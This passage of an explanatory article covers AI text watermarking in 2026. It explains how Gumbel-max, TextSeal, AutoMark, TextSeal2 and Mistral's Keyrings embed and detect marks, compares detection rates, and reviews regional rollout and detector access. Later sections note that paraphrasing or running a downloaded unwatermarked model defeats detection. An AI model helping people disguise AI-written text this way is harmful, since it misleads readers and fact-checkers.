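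Barlow complained in TechRadar that worldwide marking was an overreaction. That is reasonable if the aim is to regulate what Europeans generate, but less convincing if the aim is to let them recognise the AI text they read, because text crosses borders easily. A product review that someone in Texas wrote with ChatGPT carries no mark when a Dutch shopper reads it, whereas one written with Claude would. The drawback of Anthropic's choice is that it also marks text for people far from Europe, including those who only had Claude translate a letter they wrote themselves.

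Some people object to the watermark wherever it applies. The software developer Reece (2026) called it "largely misguided" on the day of OpenAI's announcement, without giving a reason, and hoped that OpenAI would not expand it. Information Age mentions reports of people cancelling their Claude subscriptions because they worried that others would detect their use of AI, disliked the EU's influence, or feared that the watermark would change sensitive text such as legal contracts. The last fear is the least justified, since the watermark has almost no effect where only one term is correct.

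The reports contain no figures, so the cancellations could range from a handful to a substantial loss. Some ChatGPT users had told OpenAI they would react similarly if ChatGPT were the only chatbot with a watermark. Outside the EU, Claude now has a watermark and ChatGPT doesn't. OpenAI hasn't cited this difference as a reason for its regional approach, but it is an obvious commercial advantage.

### A coin flip between two keys

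Meta's two watermarks build on Gumbel-max but avoid its repeated answers. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed flipping a coin before each token to choose between two keys. Milis and colleagues later used the same random choice for their public detector.

Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half the time both keys favour the same word, so the coin has no effect. When they disagree, the coin determines which word is used. On average, the choice keeps half of its one bit of entropy. A coin can never restore more than one bit per token, however many words are possible, but over a 200-token answer that allows a great deal of variety. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers.

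This makes detection harder, because the detector has no record of how the coin fell and has to average the scores from both keys. For a choice between two equally likely words, the key used for the choice gives an average score of 1.5, and the other key gives 1, as it would for unmarked text. The average of the two is 1.25, so the excess over unmarked text falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Averaging also reduces the random variation, but only by a factor of √2, so the detector needs about twice as much text for the same certainty.

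### Blending the key with fresh noise

AutoMark avoids this loss with a *Gaussian copula*. A copula links random quantities while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged. Here it links the key's values to fresh random noise:

1. The generator computes a value R between 0 and 1 for each token from the key and the context window, as in Gumbel-max.
2. It converts R into the matching point G on a standard bell curve. An R of 0.5 becomes 0, and an R of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
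3. It draws a fresh random number η from the same bell curve and computes ρ · G + √(1 − ρ²) · η, where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1.
4. It converts the result back into a value between 0 and 1 and applies the Gumbel-max rule to it.

The squares of the two weights in step 3 add up to 1, so the blend follows the same bell curve as the two values it combines, and the scheme is distortion-free at every ρ. When ρ is 1, the blend depends only on the key and the result is plain Gumbel-max, while a ρ of 0 gives no watermark.

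In an earlier example, the model gave "cottage" a probability of 70 per cent and "cabin" 30 per cent. The key gave them values of 0.5 and 0.9, and Gumbel-max chose "cabin" every time. With ρ at 0.8, the same key produces "cabin" about 68 per cent of the time and "cottage" otherwise. Detection requires no guesswork because each word is still scored with the same key.

The setting ρ serves much the same purpose as textGrain's entropy budget. According to *TextSeal2*, values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30, 50 and 70 per cent of a token's entropy, whatever the exact probabilities. For weak watermarks on real text, the copula's signal-to-noise ratio also averages 97 per cent of the best that any distortion-free scheme could achieve for the same loss of entropy. This weakens the case for OpenAI's design, because textGrain's optimal transport can gain only a few per cent over a method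 that needs no optimisation.

TextSeal2, which Meta published in October, keeps two keys but no longer chooses between them. It adds their bell-curve numbers, divides the sum by √2, and treats the result as a single key in the copula. The detector can do the same addition. Meta could still publish one key for public testing, but testing with that key alone detected 67 per cent of 200-token answers, compared with about 91 per cent with both keys at the same setting.

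TextSeal2 also handles rejected drafts differently in speculative decoding. It uses AutoMark's idea of a race that continues from where the losing words stopped. After the small model drafts its words, TextSeal2 runs one more race over the remaining distances to decide how many drafted words to keep and which word to add after them. The added word therefore depends on the same keys as the drafted words. Added words score 1.34 on average, close to the 1.42 for the drafted words that are kept.

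### Meta's comparison

Meta tested the methods on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It generated answers of up to 200 tokens to everyday questions and set a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. To make the comparison fair, Meta compared all methods at the same output diversity, which it measured by how much the wording of several answers to one question overlapped. These are the detection rates and their margins of error, in percentage points:

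| Method | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% (±3) | 50% (±2) |
| TextSeal | 81% (±1) | 71% (±2) |
| AutoMark | 91% (±3) | 60% (±2) |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% (±4) | 67% (±4) |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own procedure | – | 84% (±6) |
| TextSeal2 | 91% (±2) | 89% (±1) |

In ordinary generation, only TextSeal clearly falls behind. The differences among the others are within the margins of error.

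The schemes perform differently under speculative decoding, but the gap between TextSeal2 and textGrain depends on the version of textGrain. Meta's summary highlights a 22-point lead in detection rate, 89 per cent against 67, but the 67 comes from a second-key variant of textGrain that Meta put together. With OpenAI's own procedure, the gap is five points, which could be chance. TextSeal2's better-supported advantage is that it achieves a similar detection rate without that procedure's loss of about 5 per cent in tokens per round.

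The result also varies with the model. On 100-token answers without speculative decoding, TextSeal2 was 11 points ahead of textGrain on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, level on Qwen3.5-9B and 5 points behind on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. When Meta measured variety by the share of distinct four-token sequences, textGrain scored slightly higher on Qwen3.5-9B, at 66 per cent against 62.

Using a better detector made more difference than choosing among the leading watermarks. Meta repeated the test with TextSeal's weighted score, which gives less weight to words the model had almost no choice about. On 200-token answers in ordinary generation, detection of both textGrain and TextSeal2 rose from 91 to 97 per cent, SynthID-Text from 92 to 98, and TextSeal from 82 to 93. These runs used each method's standard setting, so the starting figures differ slightly from those in the table. OpenAI could make a similar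 change to its detector without changing the text ChatGPT writes, but it would have to run an extra model for each test.

### Code, rewording and speed

Every method had much less signal to detect in program code. Meta had the same model solve 500 short Python problems and checked the first 256 tokens of each solution, this time at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detection rate was 39 per cent for TextSeal, 46 for textGrain, 50 for SynthID-Text, 55 for TextSeal2 and 59 for AutoMark. With 500 problems, the gap between textGrain and SynthID-Text could easily be due to chance, but the gap between textGrain and AutoMark probably isn't. The second gap fits the theoretical result that textGrain's columns weaken its signal in predictable text.

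None of the newer designs solves the problem of editing. Meta replaced random words in 200-token answers, and separately had a small Llama model paraphrase them. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detectors still found this many:

| Method | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 20% replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
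| AutoMark | 92% | 66% | 26% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |

The last three are practically the same, as one would expect from methods that all used a window of three tokens.

Meta's TextSeal2 is faster than textGrain, though how much faster depends on the programming. Once the model has calculated its probabilities, TextSeal2 needs about 0.02 milliseconds to pick a token. Meta's full version of textGrain took 2.3 to 4.1 milliseconds when it adjusted its calculation to meet the entropy budget, on top of about 50 milliseconds for the model itself. A stripped-down version without that adjustment took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of the model's time. If OpenAI's engineers get close to the stripped-down version's speed, users won't notice the delay. If they can't do much better than the full version, textGrain will add 5 to 8 per cent to the time for every token,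 which is expensive at ChatGPT's scale.

### How far to trust the rankings

Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, tested its own watermark against a reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's settings may differ from theirs. They checked their version for errors and promised to publish their scripts and the results for each answer, which will let others repeat the work.

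OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested is harder to check because, as Rijo notes, OpenAI gave no figures. Meta's results mostly support the claim for ordinary prose. At equal variety, the textGrain detector in Meta's tests found 65 per cent of 100-token answers and SynthID-Text's found 54 per cent, while at 200 tokens the two were level. Because Meta is a competitor, its results are good evidence when they favour OpenAI. The code test gives some reason for doubt, and OpenAI's claim doesn't cover TextSeal2, which came out later.

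Meta's results are another reason to treat such rankings with care. In May, Sander and colleagues wrote that TextSeal "strictly dominates" methods like SynthID-Text in detection strength. In Meta's October comparison, TextSeal detected 81 per cent of answers in ordinary generation, while SynthID-Text detected 89 per cent. The earlier test used a larger model, answers twice as long and a lower temperature, so both results may be correct. But a company that chooses the test conditions can choose ones that suit its method, even in good faith.

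### Mistral's keyrings

Mistral began watermarking its text on 2 December, the day the grace period for older AI systems ended. Its watermark, Keyrings, also builds on Gumbel-max, but its variety comes mainly from changes between answers. Mistral has a set of keyrings, each with several keys, and secretly picks one keyring for each request. With 64 keyrings, the most Mistral tried, two people who send the same prompt have a 1 in 64 chance of getting the same keyring. Mistral can also blend in fresh noise with AutoMark's copula, which adds variety but slightly lowers the detection rate.

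A detector that tried all 64 keyrings would need a false positive rate of about 0.0016 per cent for each to keep the overall rate at 0.1 per cent. For a text of 256 tokens and a plain sum of scores, this raises the average score needed from about 1.20 to 1.28. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, weights the scores, which partly makes up for the higher threshold.

Mistral reports that its method detects 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, more than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 at a similar loss of variety. It found no significant loss of quality. A computer has checked the proofs of the method's mathematical guarantees, such as the claim that each word keeps its probability, but the evidence that it outperforms the other methods is experimental. Mistral's 91 to 95 per cent is not comparable with Meta's 91 per cent for TextSeal2, because the texts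 differ in length and subject.

OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have each published a test in which their own watermark came first or tied for first. An outside group could settle the ranking by running all the watermarks on the same texts with the companies' own code, once OpenAI releases its code for textGrain. The ranking matters less to most readers than to the companies, because the leading methods find roughly nine in ten unedited answers of 150 to 200 words in these tests, and paraphrasing defeated nearly all the marks in Meta's test of it.

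### Testing a text of unknown origin

People who receive a suspicious text usually don't know which model wrote it, if any did, and no single detector can identify text from every model. Even Claude and Gemini, which use the same basic method, have different keys. Anthropic states that its key can't show whether another company's AI wrote a text, so its detector can't distinguish an essay by Gemini from one by a person.

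The options at present are:

| Company | Where the text watermark applies | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | a limited group, as of July 2025 |
| Anthropic | listed Claude models, worldwide | organisations that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU (announced); API if the developer switches it on | researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
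| Meta | code is public; use in Meta's own chatbot unclear | anyone with the code, but only for keys they hold |
| Mistral | unclear | unclear |

A fact-checker who wants to know whether an AI wrote an anonymous letter would have to apply to at least three companies, wait for their decisions, and send the letter to each one that agrees. A positive result would be informative, but negative results from all of them wouldn't prove that a person wrote the letter.

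The EU's Code of Practice allows for a shared detector, but none seems to exist for text yet. To build one, the companies could give their keys to a common operator, but a single leak would then expose all of them to forgery. Or the operator could send each text to every company, which protects the keys but shares the text more widely. The second option looks more realistic, since such close competitors are unlikely to trust one another with their keys. It would also need common access rules, because a service open to teachers is of little use if one company admits only researchers.

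### Models that anyone can download

Keys and detectors don't help with a model that runs without a watermark. When Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers or those of a cloud partner, users can't access the software that selects the words. People who download an open model run that software themselves and can leave the watermark out. Google's and Meta's published code makes it easy to add a watermark to such a model, but only people who want one will do so.

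Anthropic and OpenAI can mark what their main chatbots write because they keep those models on servers they control or license. Meta and Mistral have released models for download, and a watermark added to their own services won't cover the copies already on other people's computers. Meta's tests used only downloadable models, which wrote unmarked text until the researchers added a watermark.

An expert named Thomson told Information Age that watermarks probably won't change ordinary users' habits, but that people with more technical knowledge may edit their text or switch to models that don't watermark. For someone who wants to hide the use of AI, running a free model on a laptop is more reliable than rewording ChatGPT's answers, because the text has no watermark to remove. Running the model takes some skill, and it will be weaker than the best commercial ones, but that hardly matters for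 a fake product review or a school essay.

Researchers have tried to build the watermark into a model's weights, the numbers that a download contains, so that the model favours certain words however people run it. But anyone who has the weights can retrain them, which may weaken the mark. A model can also pick up a watermark without anyone planning it. Sander and colleagues detected a trace of TextSeal's watermark in text from a model trained on answers that carried it. A company could use such a trace to show that a competitor had trained a downloadable model on its chatbot's answers. The trace would probably be little help to the fact-checker with one short letter, because it is likely to be fainter than the original mark.
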